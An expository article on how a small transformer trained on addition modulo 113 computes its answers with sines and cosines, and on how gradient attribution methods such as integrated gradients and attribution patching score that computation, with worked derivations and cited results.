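# Modular addition networks: what gradient attributions show and what the known algorithm says

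## What does a network trained on modular addition compute, and how do we know?

Modular addition means adding numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping only the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 makes 1. Small neural networks can learn the operation from examples, and since about 2022 these networks have been a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field of AI research that tries to work out from a trained network's weights how it turns inputs into outputs. Nobody has managed this in full for most networks, but researchers have come close for modular addition networks, where they can write down a formula made of sines and cosines that reproduces nearly all of the network's output.

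Modular addition networks are useful for checking other methods because we have a full account of how they work. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) supplied most of that account. One common method is to compute attribution scores, which measure how strongly one component influenced another or the output. Researchers usually compute these scores from gradients, the derivatives also used in training. In a large language model, it is hard to tell what the scores leave out, because nobody has a full account of the model to compare them with.

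### The task and the network

The network receives three symbols, "a b =", where the operands a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. It has to produce the remainder of a + b after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 should give 37. Each number is encoded as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. This encoding carries no information about size or order, so at the start of training 57 is no closer to 58 than to 3. Any arithmetic structure in the trained network therefore came from the training examples.

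Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. They trained for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) with weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards zero. Networks trained like this show grokking, meaning they fit their training examples early and only much later, often abruptly, begin to answer unseen examples correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. In their most extreme case, division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within a thousand steps, while accuracy on unseen pairs took close to a million steps to reach that level.

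The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a single layer. Its parts work in this order:

- The embedding turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. For an operand this amounts to looking up a row in a table that training has filled in. The network adds a second vector that marks the symbol's position.
- Attention moves information between positions. The network gives its answer at the "=" sign, so something has to bring a and b there. Four attention heads do this, each adding up transformed copies of the vectors at the earlier positions, with weights that depend on the symbols.
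- 512 neurons each take a weighted sum of the result and apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero.
- The unembedding turns what comes out into 113 logits, one unnormalised score for each candidate answer c. The highest logit is the network's answer.

The network is simpler than this list suggests. The "=" position gives almost no attention to itself (0.1% to 0.4% on average), and removing that attention changes nothing. Vectors can also bypass the neurons, but cutting that path does not change accuracy. To a good approximation, then, the logits are weighted sums of the 512 neuron activations. The weights form a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns, called the neuron-to-logit map.

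Most of the tests below measure the network's loss. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and the figures given are averages over pairs. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73. The trained network's loss is 2.4·10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.9999998 for the right answer.

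### Numbers as positions on a clock face

The learned algorithm adds numbers as angles on a circle, like hours on a clock face. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls it the Clock algorithm and illustrates it with a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours. Each hour takes up 30° of the dial, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. There is no need to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same point. Nanda and colleagues, who found the algorithm in a trained network, call it Fourier multiplication.

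A network works with numbers, so it needs coordinates for these positions. A point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1 has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. For modulus 113, the positions are like 113 marks on a dial, a little over 3° apart. The number a sits at angle wa, where w = 2π/113 in radians, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa).

Consecutive numbers can also sit k marks apart on the dial, which gives w = 2πk/113. With k = 14, the step from 0 to 1 covers 14 marks, or about 45°, and counting from 0 to 113 takes the hand round the dial 14 times. Addition still works, because the angle for a plus the angle for b is the angle for a + b. The value k is called the frequency. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers land on the same mark at any frequency. Frequencies k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same dial, so there are 56 different dials. A trained network uses a few of them together.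 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the same clock-like addition on several circles at once, each turning at its own speed.

The network represents these coordinates as Fourier features. A Fourier feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed weighted sum of them, whose value follows cos(wa) or sin(wa). For example, the embedding contains the Fourier feature cos(wa) if the same 128 weights yield cos(wa) when applied to the embedding of any operand a.

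Any list of 113 numbers, even a random one, can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of 56 cosines and 56 sines, using the discrete Fourier transform. Sines and cosines can therefore describe the embedding table whatever the network has learned, but it would be surprising if the table needed only a handful of them.

### The algorithm, step by step

For a single frequency the computation has three steps, and a fourth joins the frequencies together.

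1. Look up cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the one operand, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the other.

2. Combine them into the coordinates of the sum:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For every candidate answer c, measure how well it matches:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

4. Add these values over the frequencies in use, each with its own positive weight α:

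   logit for c = Σ α·cos(w(a+b−c))

(Readers who go to the original should know that the first identity in step 2 has a misprint there, an a in place of a b.)

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer. On the twelve-hour clock, for example, a = 10 and b = 3 sit at 300° and 90°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). Step 2 gives 0.5·0 − (−0.866)·1 = 0.866 for the cosine and (−0.866)·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5 for the sine, which are the coordinates of 30°. Candidate 1 is also at 30°, so step 3 gives 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. Candidate 2, one hour off, gets 0.866, and candidate 7, opposite candidate 1, gets −1.

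Step 1 is a table lookup. Step 3 is a weighted sum, because the factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate and can be stored in the weights. Step 4 is another sum. Only step 2 has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which no weighted sum can do. A weighted sum of such quantities has the form f(a) + g(b), so changing b from 0 to 6 would change it by the same amount for every a. But on the twelve-hour clock, that change lowers the cosine of the summed angle from 1 to −1 if a is 0, and raises it from −1 to 1 if a is 6. The network therefore needs a nonlinear operation, and Nanda and colleagues trace the products to the attention heads and the ReLU neurons working together. Zhong and colleagues found that some closely related networks use the Pizza algorithm instead, which averages the two embeddings and needs only an operation resembling an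 absolute value.

### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle, a single dial is enough to find the right answer, because cos(w(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum only when c is the right answer. But some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the right answer lands 112 marks round the dial, one mark short of a full turn, and scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer.

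Waves at other frequencies also come close to their maximum at wrong offsets, but the offsets differ. Nanda and colleagues note that frequency 35 gives −0.990 at an offset of 8, so adding the two waves removes the false peak there. At an offset of 16 both waves are high, at 0.994 and 0.961, but a third frequency, 52, lowers the sum by about 0.65 (the published value of −0.56 for this frequency does not follow from the formula). The waves reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

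If the five frequencies the network uses (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are given equal weight, the right answer scores 5. The highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away from the right one, scores 2.59. The right answer therefore leads by 2.41, compared with about 0.0015 when frequency 14 is used alone. The trained network weights its five frequencies unequally, so its highest-scoring wrong answer may be at a different offset, but combining frequencies still widens the lead.

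The number of frequencies does not have to grow much with the modulus either. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that if the frequencies are random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the correct answer a clear lead with good probability. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks also followed a logarithmic curve over a wide range of moduli. They note that single-frequency networks exist, but that training rarely produces them. Zhong and colleagues showed more directly that a few frequencies are enough for modulus 59. They reduced the embeddings of a trained Clock network to three circles, and it still answered every pair correctly.

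The frequencies a network ends up using depend on its random starting weights. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from other random starts, and each used three or four key frequencies, in different combinations. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this for simpler networks without attention. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out largest, with its input and output phases best aligned, outgrows the others during training.

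### Evidence in the weights and activations

An algorithm that solves modular addition is only a hypothesis about what a trained network computes, because the network might get the same answers in a different way.

Nanda and colleagues began by taking the Fourier transform of the embedding table across the 113 numbers. All but six of the 56 frequencies had negligible strength. Five of those six, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, also appear in later parts of the network and are called its key frequencies. The logits are sparse too. As functions of the pair (a, b), they could involve any of 12,769 Fourier components, but only twenty have appreciable size. This is as expected from the algorithm, because each key frequency contributes four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b.

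The evidence so far shows that the network has the ingredients for step 2, but not that it combines them that way. Nanda and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

The matrix that maps neuron activations to logits has a rank of about 10, although a matrix of its size could have a rank as high as 113. The logits therefore depend on only about 10 independent combinations of the neuron activations. Removing ten patterns from the matrix, a cosine and a sine over the candidates c for each key frequency, leaves less than 0.55% of its norm. These patterns are the constants cos(wc) and sin(wc) that step 3 uses.

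The next thing to check is what the neurons feed into those ten channels. For the cosine channel of frequency 14, the input measured over all pairs is mainly

44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The two coefficients are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires. The Fourier transform doesn't force this match, and the other nine channels also match their identities, including the sine channels, where the two coefficients have the same sign. This is the most informative observation in the weights and activations. A single term, 44.1·cos(w(a+b)), accounts for 93.2% of the variation in the frequency 14 channel. In the best of the ten channels, a single term accounts for 98.2%.

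The last piece of evidence comes from the logits. The network produces one logit for each of the 113 candidate answers to each of 12,769 input pairs, or about 1.44 million in total. Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula from step 4 to all of them, choosing only five weights α, one per key frequency. The five cosine terms explain 95% of the variance in the logits.

Seeing this sparse pattern depends on choosing the right coordinates. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, and earlier researchers who analysed them with the ordinary Fourier transform found all frequencies in use and no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces that result to the choice of transform, using a network trained to multiply modulo 113. Multiplication has its own version of the Fourier transform, based on writing each nonzero number as a power of one fixed number, so that multiplying numbers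 means adding their exponents. Power and colleagues had already noted that multiplying modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, up to a renaming of the symbols. A researcher who did not suspect trigonometry could likewise miss the pattern in the addition network's raw weights.

### Replacement tests

A formula that explains 95% of the variance might still miss something important. To check, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the corresponding computations from the algorithm, or deleted the frequencies the algorithm uses, and measured the loss again.

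One of these tests required a formula for single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial of degree 2 at one key frequency explains more than 85% of the neuron's variance. This polynomial is a weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb) and products of two of these.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4·10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons by their fitted polynomials | 2.48·10⁻⁷ |
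| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms of the neurons | 5.54·10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten readout directions of the neuron activations | 1.19·10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24·10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits by the five fitted cosine terms | 4.7·10⁻⁸ |

Keeping only those ten directions in the 512-dimensional activation space slightly improves the network's performance. Removing them makes it perform worse than guessing uniformly, which would give a loss of 4.73. Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies from the logits one at a time. The loss rose significantly when they deleted any of the five key frequencies, but deleting any of the other 51 did no harm.

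Differences between such tiny losses are informative. When the right answer has a probability close to 1, the loss is almost exactly the sum of e^(−gap) over the wrong answers, where the gap is the right answer's lead in logits. Shrinking every gap by a small amount therefore raises the loss by about the same fraction. Replacing 433 neurons with polynomials raised the loss by 3%, which is what would happen if every gap shrank by 0.03. The gaps must be well above 10 for the loss to be this small, so the polynomials are a very close substitute for the neurons.

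Several of the replacements lower the loss. Nanda and colleagues rightly take this as support for their reading, because the parts they removed were not helping. But an exact copy of the network would have left the loss at 2.4·10⁻⁷. The formula is a simplified version of the network that does the task somewhat better than the original, and the missing 5% of logit variance reflects something the network does that the formula omits. This omission hardly matters for predicting answers, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to account for every attribution score in the trained network, because the scores also reflect what the formula omits.

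The results also hold for other networks. In the four networks with other random starts, deleting the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss from about 2·10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, while deleting all the other frequencies lowered it to around 6·10⁻⁸. Nanda and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus, and found some version of the algorithm in every network trained with weight decay that generalised. The fit varied more than the main example suggests, with the cosine formula explaining between 84% and 99% of logit variance in all but one of these networks. It explained only 64% in the exception, which was trained on 80% of the pairs and used only two key frequencies, even though that network answered practically every pair correctly.

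The main network's weights are public. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, loaded them and reran the network, which gave the right answer for all 12,769 pairs, with a loss of 2.4122·10⁻⁷.

### What makes this a functional description

A functional description is a formula or procedure that specifies what a network, or a component of it, computes for every input in its domain. The formula in step 4 is a functional description because it gives a score for each of the 113 candidates for any of the 12,769 pairs, without running the network. It uses five frequencies and five weights.

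The trigonometric description states what the embedding holds, what the neurons pass on and what the readout does with it. Nanda and colleagues could replace each of these stages with its description and run the rest of the network as usual. The rule "add a and b and take the remainder" is much shorter and also predicts the network's answer for every pair, but it would be equally true of a network that had memorised all 12,769 answers. It gives no scores for the wrong candidates, and it can't replace a group of neurons because it doesn't describe them.

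The explanation is incomplete at the neuron layer. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that Nanda and colleagues found compact descriptions of the layer's inputs and outputs but did not explain how the layer converts one into the other. They argue that checking the layer's output on every possible input amounts to treating it as a black box. The objection is fair, but it does not undermine the formula for the network's output, because the replacement tests do not depend on how the neurons perform the conversion.

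Researchers also disagree about what the network has computed by the time attention has finished. In Zhong and colleagues' account of the Clock, the coordinates of a + b already exist before the neurons act. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of networks trained with modulus 59 and found something closer to the plain sum of the two embeddings at that point, even in networks that should have been Clocks. They conclude that a Clock in this strict sense does not arise in practice. The logits in their networks still end up roughly on a circle ordered by a + b, so the disagreement is about how the networks compute that result. Nanda and colleagues' own evidence for cos(w(a+b)) comes from the neurons' output, after the disputed stage.

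The description also covers only the whole numbers from 0 to 112, which are the only inputs the network ever receives. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change in an activation, which moves it off the 113 embeddings and into the space between them. To measure how the trained network behaves there, Fuentes and colleagues varied the embedding of an operand continuously over the plane of one key frequency and tracked the effect on the matching readout from the neurons. If the network performed the multiplication of step 2 exactly, a tiny circle of inputs would map to a circle, perhaps larger and rotated. In the trained network, it typically maps to an ellipse about twice as long as it is wide. The map also flips the circle into its mirror image at 1% of the points tested for frequency 14 and 21% for frequency 42. The network still gets every sum right, so the formula for its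 answers does not determine its derivatives, which have to be computed from the network itself.

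## What does a gradient attribution between components measure?

The derivative of an output with respect to a component is the rate at which the output changes when that component changes slightly and everything else at the same stage stays fixed. Gradient attribution methods multiply this rate by a change in the component to get a score. They differ in the size of the change they use and in where they take the derivative, and these choices can double a score or reduce a large one to zero.

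Multiplication is the hard step in modular addition, so a product of two numbers makes a good test case. If f = xy, with x = 3 and y = 2, then f = 6. The derivative with respect to x is y, which is 2, and the derivative with respect to y is x, which is 3.

### Three ways to score a product

Gradient times activation multiplies the derivative by the component's current value:

score of x = x · ∂f/∂x

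In the example, the scores are 3 · 2 = 6 for x and 2 · 3 = 6 for y. Each factor's score is always xy, so the scores add up to 2xy, twice the output. Both scores are accurate, since setting either x or y to zero lowers f by 6. The two effects overlap because the output is zero whenever either factor is zero.

Attribution patching estimates the result of an experiment called activation patching. In the experiment, researchers replace one component's activation with the value it takes on a different input, and measure how much the output changes. They need a separate run for every component, which is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and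 one gradient computation:

estimated change = (new x − x) · ∂f/∂x

If the new x is 5, the estimate is (5 − 3) · 2 = 4. This is exact because f is linear in x when y is fixed. If y also changes, from 2 to 4, the estimate for y is 2 · 3 = 6. The two estimates add up to 10, but f actually rises by 14, from 6 to 20. The missing 4 is the product of the two changes, which a first-order estimate leaves out. Gradient times activation is the same estimate with the new value set to zero and the sign reversed.

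Integrated gradients uses an average of the derivative instead of its value at one point. The average runs along a straight line from a baseline (x₀, y₀) to the actual values:

score of x = (x − x₀) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x dα, with the derivative taken at (x₀ + α(x − x₀), y₀ + α(y − y₀))

With a baseline of zero, the points on the line are (3α, 2α). The derivative with respect to x there is 2α, which averages 1, so the score for x is 3 · 1 = 3. The derivative with respect to y is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the score for y is 2 · 1.5 = 3. The scores add up to 6. In general, they add up to xy, with half going to each factor.

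The two methods agree on some functions, such as a ReLU neuron. Its derivative is constant along a line from zero, provided its bias counts as one more component, so averaging changes nothing. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses this to skip the averaging for ReLU layers. The methods disagree when components are multiplied together, and the disagreement grows with the number of factors. For a product of three components, the gradient times activation attributions add up to three times the output.

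### The axioms

It is hard to test an attribution method by experiment, because a strange score may come from the method or from the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore started from properties that they thought any method should have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one component only, and the outputs differ, that component gets a nonzero score. A component that the function does not depend on gets zero.
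- Linearity: if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

Gradient times activation fails completeness because its scores add up to 12 for an output of 6. Integrated gradients satisfies all four properties. Implementation invariance makes an algorithm harder to identify, because two networks that compute the same function in different ways must have identical scores from input to output. Any difference can only appear in scores for components inside the networks.

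More than one method satisfies the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Friedman, from economic research on cost sharing, which shows that the methods that satisfy them form a family called path methods. These add up derivatives along a path from baseline to input, which need not be straight. Suppose x rises from 0 to 3 while y stays at 0, and then y rises from 0 to 2. The output doesn't change during the first stage, so x gets 0 and y gets 6. If y rises first, x gets 6 and y gets 0. Both attributions satisfy completeness.

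Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable components alike. Averaging over several paths can also treat them alike, but may give different attributions. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the input of 1. Raising the inputs from zero one at a time, and averaging over the two possible orders, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

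Bushnaq and colleagues wanted scores between hidden layers, and they gave another reason for the straight line in *Interpretability*, a separate post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described with any set of axes. *Interpretability* therefore adds a fifth axiom, consistency under coordinate transformations. If one axis points exactly along the activation vector, the component on that axis should get the full score, and the other components, which are all zero, should get none.

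The product shows what this rules out. If we rotate the axes so that u points along (3, 2) and v is perpendicular to it, the activation has u = √13 and v = 0. Along the straight line from zero, v stays at zero, so u gets all 6. Along the path that raises x first, v leaves zero and then returns to it, and adding up the derivatives gives v a score of 15/13, about 1.15. Apollo Research sketches a proof that for every path except the straight line, there is some function for which a coordinate that is zero at both ends gets a nonzero score.

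The argument assumes that the path stays fixed when the axes rotate. A rule such as raising one coordinate at a time, in every order, and averaging the results uses different paths for each set of axes. It passes the test as worded, because only u has to increase in the new axes. But its score for one direction can depend on the choice of the other axes, which is never true of integrated gradients.

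*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four more sets of axioms, each satisfied by integrated gradients and no other method within a class of methods. Integrated gradients is therefore a natural choice for people who accept the axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

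### Objections to completeness and to the baseline

Commenters on the Apollo Research post questioned the axioms. One saw no need for completeness and doubted that any sensible method could provide it. The reply was that completeness normalises the scores, and that numbers without some such bound hardly count as attributions. But the reply was tentative, noting that the post's title calls the method "decent" rather than correct.

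In the product example, the two sides seem to want answers to different questions. Someone who wants to know what would happen without x needs the answer 6, because no single removal changes the output by 3. Someone who wants to divide the output into shares needs completeness, meaning that the numbers add up to 6, but requiring completeness is wrong when measuring the effects of removals.

The same commenter saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. Integrated gradients gives that point as much weight as the actual input, which causes the halving in the product because the other factor averages half its true size along the line. The objection is especially strong for modular addition networks, because training never produced an activation halfway between zero and a number's embedding, and the network's behaviour there may have little to do with how it adds.

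Then there is the choice of baseline. For f = xy, x gets (x − x₀)(y + y₀)/2 and y gets (y − y₀)(x + x₀)/2, so the scores depend heavily on where the line starts:

| Method, at x = 3 and y = 2 | Score of x | Score of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

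In the last row, y gets zero attribution because it already has its baseline value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example. If a patient's blood sugar and its baseline are both zero, blood sugar gets zero attribution, even though that level would be fatal.

Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose the activations that the scores start from. Zero is a problem because a zero input to a layer often does not produce a zero output. The average activation over the dataset has a similar problem, because feeding one layer's average into the next usually does not produce the next layer's average. In both cases, the scores for one layer no longer add up to the activations that the next layer's scores start from.

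Researchers who study language models often take the baseline from a second prompt that differs in one detail, such as a name. They still have to choose that prompt, and *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several findings that the components such methods pick out depend on this choice. The paper proposes a method that doesn't need a second prompt.

A more practical objection was that integrated gradients is slower than setting a component to its baseline and rerunning the network. Apollo Research agreed that it is slower for a single pair of components. But measuring every pair between two layers of d components each takes about d² runs by resetting components, and about d gradient computations for each point on the line with integrated gradients.

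### Averaging over a dataset

All the scores so far are for one input. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted an interaction graph for a whole network, with features as nodes and one number for each edge between successive layers. They get that number by squaring the score on each input, averaging the squares and taking the square root (the root mean square).

A plain average would let positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the output is xy, where x and y are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The integrated gradients score of x is xy/2, which is ½ on half of the inputs and −½ on the other half. The plain average of these scores is zero even though the output depends on x, while their root mean square is ½.

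The averaged score is also ½ for f = −xy, so an edge in the graph does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the next one. It also does not show which inputs mattered, because a score of 1 on every input has the same root mean square as a score of 10 on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest. Averaging absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues do, would give 1 and 0.1, but it also discards the sign. Completeness is lost too, since the two averaged scores in the ±1 example add up to 1 while the average output is zero. Apollo Research accepts this, and reports no case in which an obviously important feature got an averaged score of zero, as long as the features were well chosen.

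One commenter suggested working with single inputs instead, because patterns across a dataset can hide what happens in particular cases. The reply was that for a single input, the direction that mattered is trivially the direction of the activation vector itself, so every input would have its own feature. Finding the directions that a network uses repeatedly requires looking at many inputs together.

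### Saturation

A derivative describes a function only near one point, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient times activation gives x a score of zero, although x is responsible for the whole output. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the line from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and x gets a score of 2 · ½ = 1.

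The loss of a well-trained modular addition network is flat in this way because its derivative with respect to the right answer's logit is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. At a loss of 2.4·10⁻⁷, 1 − p is also about 2.4·10⁻⁷, and the right answer must lead each wrong one by about 20 logits. If a single component supplied that entire lead, gradient times activation on the loss would give it a score of about 5·10⁻⁶ in size. Removing it would raise the loss to 4.73, about a million times the size of that score. Nanda and colleagues saw a jump of this kind when they removed the ten readout directions.

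Averaging over pairs also distorts the scores, because 1 − p differs from pair to pair. The root mean square of scores computed on the loss mostly reflects the pairs where p is smallest.

Using a logit as the target avoids the problem, since logits do not flatten out as the network becomes more certain. But a single-logit target still gives a score to a component that raises all 113 logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking the difference between the right logit and a wrong one cancels such shared effects, which is partly why Nanda recommends logit differences for language models.

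Flat regions inside the network remain a problem even when the target is changed. Attention weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. When one key vector changes, its weight p responds at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a weight of one half and 0.001 at a weight of 0.999. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching badly underrated many of the vectors that set attention weights, and traced this to saturation. To address this, they recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network.

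They also found components that the method missed because two effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers. If the method overestimates the second effect by 10%, it gives a total of 0.1 instead of 1.

### How closely do the scores match interventions?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient scores with activation patching in language models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were recalling facts, comparing numbers, and identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they measured the gradient scores' average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

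| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two names | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, comparing numbers | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Averaging along the line helped in every case where it was computationally feasible, but sometimes only a little. The large errors that remain are surprising because, by completeness, an exact average along one component's line would reproduce the effect of patching that component. Either the output bends very sharply between the ten points or something else in the set-up differs.

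The rank correlation between attribution patching and activation patching (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across models. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to a change. The curvature of the component's own activation function barely predicted the error.

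These results support using gradient scores to pick candidates and then testing those candidates by intervention, as both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues recommend. Even if a gradient score matched activation patching perfectly, it would still measure only how much the output changes. Nanda similarly says that, in the task with two names, patching tracks where information about the repeated name travels, "not what computation is done with that information".

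### Strength without function

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted their scores only for finding modules, which are groups of features that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network. This required one number per pair of features. They tried the method on a modular addition transformer, among other networks.

According to the reply about averaging in the post's discussion, although averaging loses information about what an interaction does, it preserves the interaction's strength because strength is a single number. This requires a threshold for keeping an edge that is low enough to catch interactions that matter on only a handful of inputs. The stated goal was a well-founded way to tell whether an interaction is strong or weak, not "a description of what the interaction is doing computationally."

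## What would attributions show if the network were exactly the trigonometric formula?

Attribution scores from a trained network depend on both the attribution method and how the network departs from the formula. With the exact formula, anything the scores leave out is due to the method. The derivations in this section are original except where a source is credited, and they include every step so that readers can check them.

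One frequency is enough to begin with. Let the coordinates of the two operands be

x₁ = cos(wa), x₂ = sin(wa), y₁ = cos(wb), y₂ = sin(wb)

and let those of the candidate answer be u₁ = cos(wc) and u₂ = sin(wc). The logit for c is then

Q = (x₁y₁ − x₂y₂)·u₁ + (x₁y₂ + x₂y₁)·u₂

Zhong and colleagues write the Clock's logit in the same way. When the four inputs are the coordinates of actual numbers, Q equals cos(w(a+b−c)). Q is also defined for other input values, which is necessary for taking derivatives.

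The public network places the operands nearly on a circle, as the formula assumes. Fuentes and colleagues explain that, for each frequency w, the matching part of a number a's embedding is exactly cos(wa) times one fixed vector plus sin(wa) times another. At the network's key frequencies, these two vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length. Their condition numbers are between 1.00 and 1.03, where 1 would mean a perfect circle.

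### The gradient at the right answer

Differentiating Q with respect to the coordinates of a gives

∂Q/∂x₁ = y₁u₁ + y₂u₂ = cos(w(c−b))

∂Q/∂x₂ = y₁u₂ − y₂u₁ = sin(w(c−b))

These are the coordinates of the number c − b. If c is the right answer, c − b equals a, up to a multiple of the modulus, so the gradient with respect to x is (cos(wa), sin(wa)), which is x. By the same steps, the gradient with respect to y is y.

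A gradient equal to the activation points straight outwards from the centre of the circle. Every number lies at the same distance from the centre, so replacing one number with another turns the vector without changing its length. To first order, the logit would rise if the vector got longer, but turning the vector has no effect because the right answer's cosine is at its peak. Turning it by a small angle θ lowers the logit by 1 − cos θ, or about θ²/2, which appears in the second derivative but not in the gradient.

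Attribution patching does register the turn, because it multiplies the gradient by a finite change. Replacing a by a′ changes the right answer's logit by

(x′ − x)·x = cos(w(a′−a)) − 1

As with f = xy, this is exact. On the twelve-hour clock, replacing 2 by 3 lowers the logit by 0.134 and replacing 2 by 8, on the opposite side, lowers it by 2, whatever the value of b.

### Two operands and one logit

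For the right answer, gradient times activation gives cos²(wa) to x₁ and sin²(wa) to x₂, which add up to 1. The coordinates of b also get 1 in total, so the scores add up to 2, although Q is 1.

This is the doubling that f = xy showed earlier. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove a general version in *LibraGrad*, a study of image models. If two functions each have scores that add up to their output, bias terms included, then the scores of their product add up to exactly twice its output. They fix this by halving the gradient through each factor. Completeness alone does not require an even split, because any two weights that add up to 1 would also restore it.

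Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero does split evenly. As in the earlier product example, its scores are half those of gradient times activation. For the right answer they are

½cos²(wa), ½sin²(wa), ½cos²(wb), ½sin²(wb)

Each operand gets ½ for every pair (a, b), and the total is 1.

For a wrong candidate c, each operand's total attribution is Q/2, half the logit, because x₁·∂Q/∂x₁ + x₂·∂Q/∂x₂ = Q for every c.

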